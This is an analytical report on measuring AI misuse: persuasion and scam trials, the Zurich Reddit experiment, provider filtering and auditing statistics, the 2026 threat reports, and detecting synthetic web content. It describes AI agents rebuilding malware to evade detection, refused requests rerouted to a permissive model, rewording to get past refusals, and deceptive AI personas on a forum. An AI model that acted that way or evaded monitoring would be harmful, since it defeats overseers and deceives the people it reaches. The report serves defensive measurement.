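In romance-baiting, criminals spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) simulated the trust-building stage. Of 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Each chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Both models are now well out of date.

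Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human partners, based on a combined score from standard questionnaires (p = 0.007; a gap this large would be rare if there were no real difference). On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

The compliance result is weaker than it looks. Only about ten people installed the app the AI recommended, and about four installed the human's. Because each participant met both partners, the appropriate test depends on how many people installed both apps, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, and it falls below the usual 0.05 only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity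 tool, so some participants may have preferred the tool itself.

The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so the study probably overstates the AI's advantage over them.

Gressel and colleagues took more precautions than an email trial needs. They screened people for severe distress and kept the conversations platonic. Software searched the chats for worrying words, staff read the chats twice a day, and the team could stop a conversation at any time. After the debriefing, participants could have their data deleted. The team recorded no harm, but the debriefing can be painful: one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

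### Which way the results are biased

A condition that changes the measured success rate doesn't necessarily change the comparison between AI and human writers in the same way.

| Condition in a trial | Effect on the success rate | Effect on AI's measured advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers expect odd messages | Too low | Unclear |
| Email filters are off, or testers adjust messages to pass them | Too high | Too low, if varied AI messages get past filters more often than copied ones |
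| Testers send only the most persuasive messages | Too high for a careless criminal, fair for a careful one | Too high, if they select only among the AI messages |
| The outcome is a click | Far too high as an estimate of losses | Probably too high, if better messages attract people who back out later |
| Testers don't choose vulnerable victims | Too low | Unclear |
| The test ends after a few messages or days | Too low | Too low, because persistence costs a model little |

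A trial of phone calls gives some idea of how much suspicion affects results. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) recruited 240 people online for calls from AI voice agents that tried to extract sensitive information. The share of participants who gave information away was 77% among those told nothing about the risks of disclosure and 33% among those given the strongest warning. A consent form that mentions only a study on emails is a much milder warning, so the bias in the phishing trials is probably smaller than this difference.

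Filters are easier to account for, because a tester can measure them separately by sending the same messages to dummy accounts with normal filtering. If only 20% of messages arrived and 54% of the people who received one clicked, about 11% of the messages sent would lead to a click. The 2024 trial adjusted its control email until all the tested email programs accepted it, so the control's 12% click rate also applies to a message that has passed the filters.

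Only 60 of the 101 people in that trial clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true success rate could be higher because some people may not have checked their email. That is right for the rate among people who read the message, but criminals' targets also neglect their inboxes, so the rate per message delivered is the better guide to a real campaign.

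Criminals screen potential victims. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described asking new contacts about their jobs, families and investments, and dropping those who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply. If 5% of the public would comply with a request but 20% of the people who survive such screening would, a trial on ordinary volunteers understates the success rate at that stage by a factor of four. The romance study is also biased in the other direction, because its participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many people who receive a message from a stranger never answer it.

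Seven days is also short for this fraud. The researchers chose that limit partly to keep participants from becoming too attached, so protecting them made the test less realistic.

### From a click to a loss

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organisation sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that asked for login details, they submitted them in response to 3% of emails. If those campaigns had a typical click rate, about a quarter of clicks led to submitted login details. The emails predate modern chatbots, so the figures are a guide to how many people drop out at each step, not to what AI can achieve.

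Even a stolen password doesn't always lead to a loss, because the account may need a second proof of identity or a bank may notice the payment. One 85-year-old who clicked in the Reuters test had earlier given his card details to a real scammer, and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

In the same data, employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't, even though each click had taken them to a page of security advice. A criminal who returns to earlier victims will therefore get a higher click rate than the average. If clicks were independent, ten emails with a 12.5% click rate would catch about 74% of employees at least once. The real figure will be lower because clicks are concentrated among the same people.

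Heiding and colleagues had no data on how often a phishing click leads to money, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. Applied to 1,000 AI emails with a 54% click rate, that range gives 3 to 43 paying victims. At their assumed $136 per victim, the revenue would be between about $440 and $5,800. The uncertainty about how many clicks lead to payment is thirteenfold, far larger than the uncertainty about the click rate. Their estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on the same assumption, and they acknowledge leaving out the time criminals spend turning clicks into money.

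Besides using a fake login page, testers could give each volunteer a small sum in a study account and see who agrees to transfer it. This would be closer to a real loss because volunteers would have money to lose, though they may be more careless with it than with their own savings.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of suspicious volunteers by running their experiment on people who had not volunteered. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million people. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

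Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned versions. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's past posts. Both versions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had earned deltas before. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best.

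| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The setting was far more natural than a paid survey, but the human comparison was not randomised. Ordinary users chose which posts to answer and didn't write 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the overall rate from about 15% to under 7%, still above the human figure. A delta is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, and people who post on this forum have asked others to argue with them.

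None of the users had consented, and the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, when the researchers contacted them as part of what they called a disclosure step (Ho, 2025).

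The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also had a scientific argument, since paid participants who know that researchers are watching may not behave as they would elsewhere. The university's ethics committee had approved the study.

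Critics replied that manipulating people without their consent is not low-risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members.

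The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to oppose publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit then announced that it would pursue legal action. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university told 404 Media the results would not be published, and that it promised stricter ethics review, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them.

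The researchers wronged users by experimenting on them without their consent, but this also made the experiment realistic, because users who didn't know they were in a study argued with the accounts in good faith. The accounts' made-up personal histories also made the test a closer match, since an influence operation would invent the same kinds of history.

### Advance consent and delayed disclosure

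The Zurich team had planned from the start to tell the community at the end, so delayed disclosure alone doesn't resolve the objection. In a debriefing, researchers can correct false beliefs and offer to delete data, but by then people can no longer refuse to take part. The debriefing may also miss people who deleted their posts, and readers who saw a false story about rape but never replied. It works better as an addition to consent, as in the romance study, where people had agreed to take part in research and could leave, even though they didn't know that one partner was an AI.

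Advance general consent is a better approach, in which people agree to receive messages that may try to mislead them at some point in the coming months, without being told the date, sender or form. This is more honest than the wording in the phishing trials. "Targeted marketing emails" was false, and "behavioral study on emails" was true but too vague to tell people they were agreeing to be deceived.

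The drawback is that people become more suspicious, and the most wary may decline to join. Testers can estimate the effect of suspicion by randomly choosing when to test each person. If people tested after three months click much more often than those tested after a week, suspicion was lowering the early click rate. If the rate levels off, the remaining effect is probably small.

General consent also needs limits on topics and personal data. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that tells its staff about a phishing test, then sends them simple fake phishing emails. The administration finds the emails too unrealistic, so the next round uses a language model trained on the staff's own correspondence. Agreeing to receive the first kind of email doesn't imply agreeing to the second, and an employer's approval doesn't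 replace its employees' consent.

On a public forum, even well-worded consent covers only the people who gave it. Moderators can allow an experiment, but they can't consent for millions of members, and people who haven't consented will read what the AI accounts write. Researchers can avoid this by using a private forum where all participants have consented.

Researchers can study persuasion while being open with participants. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that the information might be inaccurate. The models still persuaded people, and everyone whom the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving. Such a study can't measure how effectively hidden AI accounts persuade people who suspect nothing. Researchers can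 get some of that evidence by observing real propaganda campaigns, without deceiving anyone themselves.

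## Measuring misuse in an AI provider's own traffic

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers receives every request that malicious users send to that model. It can therefore observe real misuse without recruiting volunteers or building replicas, including failed attempts that left no victim to report them. But misuse is hard to find because almost all of the traffic is innocent and malicious users try to blend in.

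### What a provider counts

A provider measures misuse in several steps, and each step produces a different count. The provider first writes a policy that defines misuse. Automatic filters then screen the traffic, people review what the filters flag, and investigators link accounts that seem to belong to the same group. The provider can ban those accounts and publish a report.

| Step | What the provider can count | What can change the count while misuse stays the same |
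|---|---|---|
| Policy definition | Nothing yet, but the policy decides what every later count includes | A new or broader rule |
| Automatic screening | Flagged requests or conversations | A new threshold or a better filter |
| Human review | Conversations that reviewers confirm as misuse | More reviewers, or different instructions for them |
| Linking of accounts | Accounts and operations | Better ways to trace accounts to one group |
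| Enforcement | Banned accounts | Banned users who open new accounts |
| Reporting | Published cases | The choice of which cases to publish |

In May 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that investigators traced the request to a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the connection, but the operator returned with new identities within days.

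A provider could count this case as one request, one reseller, dozens of users, or a number of accounts that grows each time the operator returns. It might not count the case as weapons misuse, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A provider that counts breaches of its access rules would include all of these users, while one that requires proof of a weapons purpose would include none.

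Counting accounts is a poor substitute for counting people in other cases too. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts and claimed to have profiled 6,388 people. Some attackers use no account of their own and instead steal customers' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and that tell the provider whom to bill. The attackers' requests then appear under the customer's name.

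Companies also draw on different evidence. Google's September 2026 report combined misuse of its Gemini models with investigations by its security company Mandiant and activity on crime forums, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). A count from that mixture can't be compared with a count of banned ChatGPT accounts. Even comparing two counts of banned accounts means little without knowing each company's traffic volume and its filters' error rates. If one company bans 200 accounts and another bans 2,000, the second may have more misuse, more users or better filters.

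No common standard fixes this yet. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. In its earlier draft on misuse, NIST recommends that developers define which events they will report and put verified cases into a common format. That would make the published cases easier to compare, but misuse rates would still require traffic figures and error rates.

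### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider screens a million conversations, of which 100 are real misuse. Its filter flags 90% of the misuse (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations (its false-positive rate).

true flags = 100 × 90% = 90

false flags = 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are real = 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

About 11 of every 12 flags are false, even though the filter rarely flags any one innocent conversation, because there are about 10,000 innocent conversations for each misuse. Reporting all 1,090 flags as misuse would give a count 11 times the true number.

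The number of flags is also a poor guide to trends. If an update raised the filter's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, it would add about 100 false flags, as many as there are real misuses in the million.

NIST suggests tiered detection, in which cheap automatic methods scan the traffic and people check what they find. A provider can add a tier in between. If a slower and more expensive model reread the 1,090 flagged conversations and kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 81 real and 50 false cases would remain. Reviewers would then read 131 conversations instead of 1,090, and 62% of them would be misuse. Staff would also see fewer innocent users' conversations. But the second model would discard nine real cases, so the sensitivity of the two tiers together would be 81%. The 5% may also be too low, because the second model may well make the same mistakes as the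 first on crime fiction or security coursework.

### Auditing the traffic that nobody flagged

Confirmed cases don't show how many the filter missed, so the provider can estimate that number by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

In the example, the filter missed 10 misuses among 998,910 unflagged conversations, or about one in 100,000. An audit of 10,000 of those conversations would have a 90% chance of finding no misuse. If it found none, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which allows for about 300 misses across all unflagged conversations. The filter's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 23% (90 of 390) to 100%.

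Reviewers would have to read about 260,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 10. At two minutes each, that is roughly 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Auditing for common violations takes much less work. If 1% of unflagged conversations broke a rule against spam, reviewers could estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points from a sample of 10,000.

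A provider can learn more from the same 10,000 reviews by concentrating some of them where misses are likely. Most filters give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose that 20,000 conversations fall just below the threshold and contain eight of the 10 misses. If reviewers read a random quarter of these conversations, they should find about two misses. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of eight, but with only two found, the true number could be from two to about 26.

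The other 5,000 reviews go to a random sample of the remaining 978,910 conversations. If reviewers find no misuse in the sample, those remaining conversations could still contain almost 600 misses. The targeted audit is therefore good at finding near misses but weak at finding misuse that looks entirely ordinary. Reviewers may not recognise that kind of misuse even when they read it, in which case a larger sample won't help.

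Providers can also test their filters with invented misuse, and NIST recommends regular red-teaming of detection systems. If testers plant 200 cases and the filter flags 180, its sensitivity to those cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. This takes far less work than a random audit. But the result applies only to misuse the testers thought of, and real actors may be better at hiding.

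Reports from other companies give a provider another way to check its filter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. If partners reported 50 abusive accounts and a provider's filter had already flagged 30 of them, the filter's sensitivity to that kind of account would be about 60%. The accounts that partners notice may be easier or harder to catch than other abusive accounts, so the 60% may not apply to all misuse.

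### Summaries that protect privacy

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, lets staff study patterns of use without reading individual conversations. A language model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic. The system groups conversations with similar meanings, and a model told to leave out private details writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for personal information.

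Analyzing many conversations together can reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts' prompts had a similar structure, but each conversation looked acceptable when read alone.

Clio is much less useful for counting rare misuse. Its minimum group size protects innocent people's privacy but also hides a lone attacker, and lowering it would make descriptions more likely to identify someone. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers on this trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also warn that patterns from one AI system may not apply to others, which may have different capabilities and users. A provider could use Clio to notice a new kind of misuse, then build a filter for it and estimate how common it is by auditing samples.

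### The threat reports of 2026

The main AI companies publish some of their findings in threat reports, which are mostly case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one influence operation from Russia and another from Iran. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names in about a dozen real media outlets.

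OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact at five, the second-highest level on a scale researchers developed for influence operations. The operation had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had rated two groups of accounts at the lowest level because their posts drew little or no engagement. Simply counting operations would give them all the same weight.

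Traffic can also be misleading about impact, because a user's messages are good evidence of what the user requested but weak evidence of what happened afterwards. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of them. CNA reports that the operators had also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's latest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, it describes attackers who use AI agents to study newly released security fixes and build attacks before organisations install the fixes. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

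Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Unlike case studies, these percentages have a clear denominator. But they count intrusions, not uses of a model, so they can't show how many of the phishing messages AI wrote or how much of the increase AI caused.

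Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed of the recent reports. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to weapons development.

### One espionage operation in full

One group in that report, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, spied on governments, militaries and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. At least one of its operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

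The group used AI at every stage of its operations. AI workflows researched targets, set up the websites behind phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. Claude also ran commands inside some victims' systems under the group's direction and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. The group's members stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows' instructions.

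Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

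Some victims were hard to reach directly, so the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to send malware to particular guests. Microsoft had published a report on this method in July 2026, which provides some outside confirmation of this part. Anthropic disrupted the group's activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

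The case is stronger evidence of capability than most authorised tests because the targets were real, their defenders had not agreed to be tested, and the theft did damage. It shows that a capable group could use the Claude models of the time throughout an espionage operation and automate much of the work.

The case doesn't give a success rate, because the counts of eight organisations that lost email records and 20 targets are both minimums, and the 20 include organisations that the group had only scouted or planned to attack. The case also doesn't measure marginal risk. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments long before it could have used Claude, and nobody can observe what the group would have achieved in 2026 without AI. Anthropic judges the model's contribution by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no control group. It also qualifies its claim about defenders,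 writing that capable attackers can "at least in theory" evade detection faster than defenders can respond.

Readers can learn even less from the case about how common such groups are. There could be two or two hundred. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That choice affects every percentage calculated from the report. For example, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, but the share of such operations among all cyber misuse of Claude is probably lower, because a case in which a criminal asks for help with one script isn't novel enough to publish.

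### Replaying past misuse on a new model

A developer can also use past misuse to test a new model before release. In replay testing, the developer takes requests from confirmed misuse cases, removes personal details, gives the requests to the new model, and grades the answers. Because the requests come from real malicious users, replay avoids much of the guesswork of writing test prompts. NIST advises developers to plan how the misuse they find will inform later decisions about development and release, and replay is a direct way to use those findings.

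The developer should run the old model again on the same requests, because comparing the two models request by request gives a more precise result. Suppose the old model gives harmful help on 60 of 500 requests and the new one on 35. The new model refuses 30 that the old one answered, and answers five that the old one refused. The improvement is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Testing the models on separate sets of 500 requests would give a standard error of about 1.8 points.

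Rerunning the old model also keeps a developer from mistaking chance for improvement, since models don't always give the same answer to the same request. Suppose a model gives harmful help on a random 10% of attempts, whatever the request. If a developer collects 100 requests where it did so and replays them on the same model, it will help with only about 10. A developer who compared those 10 with the original 100 would wrongly conclude that the model had become 90% safer.

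Since GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have included tests based on production traffic. OpenAI built these "production benchmarks" around difficult conversations where its existing models did not yet respond well, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a 10% failure rate would not mean that a model mishandles 10% of harmful requests.

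A replayed request was also written for the older model. Users may have spent days finding wording that got past that model's refusals, and they will look for different wording once the new model is out. They also asked only for what they thought the old model could do. If it could write a short script but not run an intrusion for hours, the stored requests will be mostly about scripts. Replay can then make a more capable model look safe because the set contains none of the tasks that only the newer model can do.

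Long conversations cause a related problem because the stored history contains the old model's replies, and the user's later messages respond to them. If the new model would have refused at the second message, its answer to the tenth has little practical meaning. If the new model would have been more helpful early on, the user might have gone further. A developer can have another model play the user from the point where the answers differ, but the rest of the conversation is then simulated.

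Finally, replay can include only the misuse that the provider detected and kept. Requests that a filter caught are probably more obvious than those it missed, so a new model may refuse them more easily. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the model handles requests that no one noticed. The developer may also have trained the new model on the same cases, and should hold some back from training to use for testing.

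### What providers cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see the requests. Help Net Security describes PromptLock, experimental ransomware that received its code from an open-weight model on the attacker's own server. ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew-language article on Google's September report, describes a Chinese espionage group that installed open models on its victims' cloud systems, where commercial providers couldn't monitor their use. OpenAI notes in its June report that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run locally.

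A provider's own traffic doesn't show misuse of open-weight models run elsewhere, and those models have serious capabilities. Microsoft found that open-weight models were only seven months behind closed ones at coordinating attacks, according to Help Net Security. The missing data also makes trends harder to interpret. If a provider tightens its safeguards and half of its malicious users switch to an open model, its count of misuse may fall by half while the total harm stays the same.

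Actors who stay with commercial models may divide their work between several of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. When Claude refused a request, the reseller in the virus case automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic would have seen a refused request and no harm, while the competitor may have seen a single question without its context.

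If two companies each report their part of the same operation under different names, anyone who adds up their reports will count it twice. Companies can avoid this by sharing evidence, but Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent.

Some misuse can't be recognized from the conversation alone, even when the provider has all of it. The influence operators in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format data for spreadsheets, which is ordinary office work. They also asked for comments about electricity prices that a real American might have written, and the deception lay in who would post them. A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect this, and one strict enough to flag every such request would mostly flag innocent users. Investigators have to rely on other evidence, such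 as links between accounts or the places where the text later appears.

Providers also agree not to store some customers' conversations, which limits later review and audits. The reseller in the virus case used a service of this kind to hide its users' requests. Suppose a provider can audit 80% of its traffic and estimates that this part contains 80 misuses. Scaling up to all traffic gives 100, which is correct only if misuse is equally common in the part it can't audit. If malicious users choose that part and misuse is five times as common there, the true total is 180.

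## Measuring AI-generated content in circulation

Much of the AI-generated content that a provider can't see in its own traffic ends up on public websites and social media, where outsiders can count it. They need to ask separately how much content is synthetic, how much of the synthetic content is harmful, and what effect the harmful content has.

The number of synthetic posts can be far larger than the number that cause harm. Suppose that 20% of a million posts are synthetic, 1% of the synthetic posts are part of frauds, and one in 1,000 of those fraudulent posts costs someone money. That makes 200,000 synthetic posts, of which 2,000 are fraudulent and two lead to a loss. If the synthetic share doubles because more people use AI to tidy their writing, the number of losses may not change.

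### How a prevalence study works

To measure prevalence, the share of a population that has some property, researchers first choose the population. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language web pages in a July 2026 snapshot. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The 10% figure describes what is online, including many pages older than chatbots, while the 35% figure is closer to what people publish now. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of the method, and those pages may not be typical.

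The researchers then need a sampling frame, the list they draw items from. They often use Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages about once a month. It leaves out apps, pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers, so it misses many of the large social media platforms. On those platforms, researchers often have to search by keyword. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) used election terms to collect images from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and left out X accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. The follower minimum probably also removed some newly created propaganda accounts.

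A simple random sample may contain too few rare but important items. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They included all of the roughly 900 most central websites in each snapshot, sampled the rest, and weighted the results to match the archive.

Researchers also choose whether to count items or views. Synthetic posts could make up 10% of all posts but get only 2% of the views, and both figures would be correct. Views are the better measure for propaganda, which has no effect on people who never see it. For sexual images made without consent, it makes more sense to count images or victims, because an image can harm the person it shows even if few people see it.

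Detectors can help identify synthetic items, but people usually have to judge which ones are harmful. They need written rules, and several people should label some of the same items independently. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their alpha was 0.89 for whether a post was political, though they checked this on only 30 posts.

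The margin of error should account for both sampling error and the detector's mistakes. It should also allow for clustering, because pages on the same website tend to be alike.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector flags some human-made items and misses some synthetic ones, so the flagged share differs from the true prevalence:

flagged share = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false-positive rate

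Solving this for the true prevalence gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of posts, its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 3%. The estimated prevalence of AI-generated posts is (5 − 3) / (80 − 3), or about 2.6%. If the false-positive rate is 5% instead of 3%, the estimate is zero, because human-made posts alone would produce that many flags. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here. If the sensitivity is 60% instead of 80% and the false-positive rate is still 3%, the estimate rises only to 3.5%.

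The error rates are also estimates. If the 5% comes from a random sample of 10,000 posts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 3.1%. If the researchers measured the error rates on 1,000 human-made and 1,000 synthetic posts, the uncertainty in those rates widens the interval to about 1.1% to 4.0%. Almost all of the extra width comes from the false-positive rate, so measuring that rate on more human-made posts would improve the estimate more than collecting a larger sample.

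### Why detectors lose accuracy

A detector trained on examples learns the statistical traces of the models that generated them. A new model may leave different traces that make the detector less sensitive, and researchers may not notice until someone collects labelled examples from that model. Visokay and colleagues had to measure sensitivity partly on text from 2023-era models, although the web pages they studied run to August 2026. Their statistical model allows sensitivity to change after 2021. But a change in sensitivity can produce the same number of flags as a change in prevalence, so the result depends on how large a change in sensitivity they assumed was likely.

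Accuracy also varies by language. The main detector, a free model called Open Pangram, detected about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages. A newer commercial detector from the same company detected 71% of the same non-English texts.

Edited content is even harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what should count as AI-generated. On English texts that people had written together with AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% and a second detector flagged 34%. Images lose some of the traces of AI generation when a platform compresses them or a user crops them.

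False-positive rates can change as well. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human-written test texts. They assume that web pages from before 2022, which predate ChatGPT, contain almost no AI text, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Using the 1% rate in the correction for the mixed-language pages would give a false estimate that AI had written about 38% of them.

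The remedy is to measure error rates on the same kind of material as the study. Visokay and colleagues used the old pages, which can measure false positives but not sensitivity. The Canadian study tested its detector on labelled images from its own social media data. The detector correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fake ones.

### Estimating a share without judging single items

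Weixin Liang and colleagues' method, as Visokay and colleagues describe it, infers the share of AI-modified text in a large collection from shifts in how often words appear, rather than by classifying individual documents. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts that people wrote and 11% of abstracts that a model wrote. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, the AI share is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. This is the same algebra as the detector correction, with the word as a very weak detector. The real method finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best fits the frequencies of many words.

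The method doesn't require anyone to decide who wrote a particular abstract, so no author is accused of using AI. But it needs a large collection of abstracts, and it assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption may be wrong, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to use its characteristic words.

The words typical of AI writing also change over time. Bestvater and colleagues counted such words, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 in early 2026. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Counting these words alone would have missed that growth, so the reference samples of AI writing need regular updates.

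### What watermarks and provenance records add

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file, such as which camera or program created it. Both can identify an item's origin without relying on style, so a valid watermark or record is usually much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

Researchers can't treat the share of content that carries an AI mark as the share that is synthetic. If 2% of all images carry a readable mark, and 40% of synthetic images carry one, then 5% of all images are synthetic. In practice nobody knows the second figure, because it depends on which generators people use and how many marks survive editing. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that people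 can fake or remove watermarks and that provenance rules are hard to enforce for open-source models. Malicious users have the most reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark, so marks are probably least common on the synthetic content they make. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) also warns that platforms that label AI content risk making unmarked content look trustworthy.

### How much of the web is synthetic

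Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages they could measure in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from less than 5 points a year over the previous two years. The share was about 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages without English. It was about 30% on .com websites and about 6% on .gov and .edu websites.

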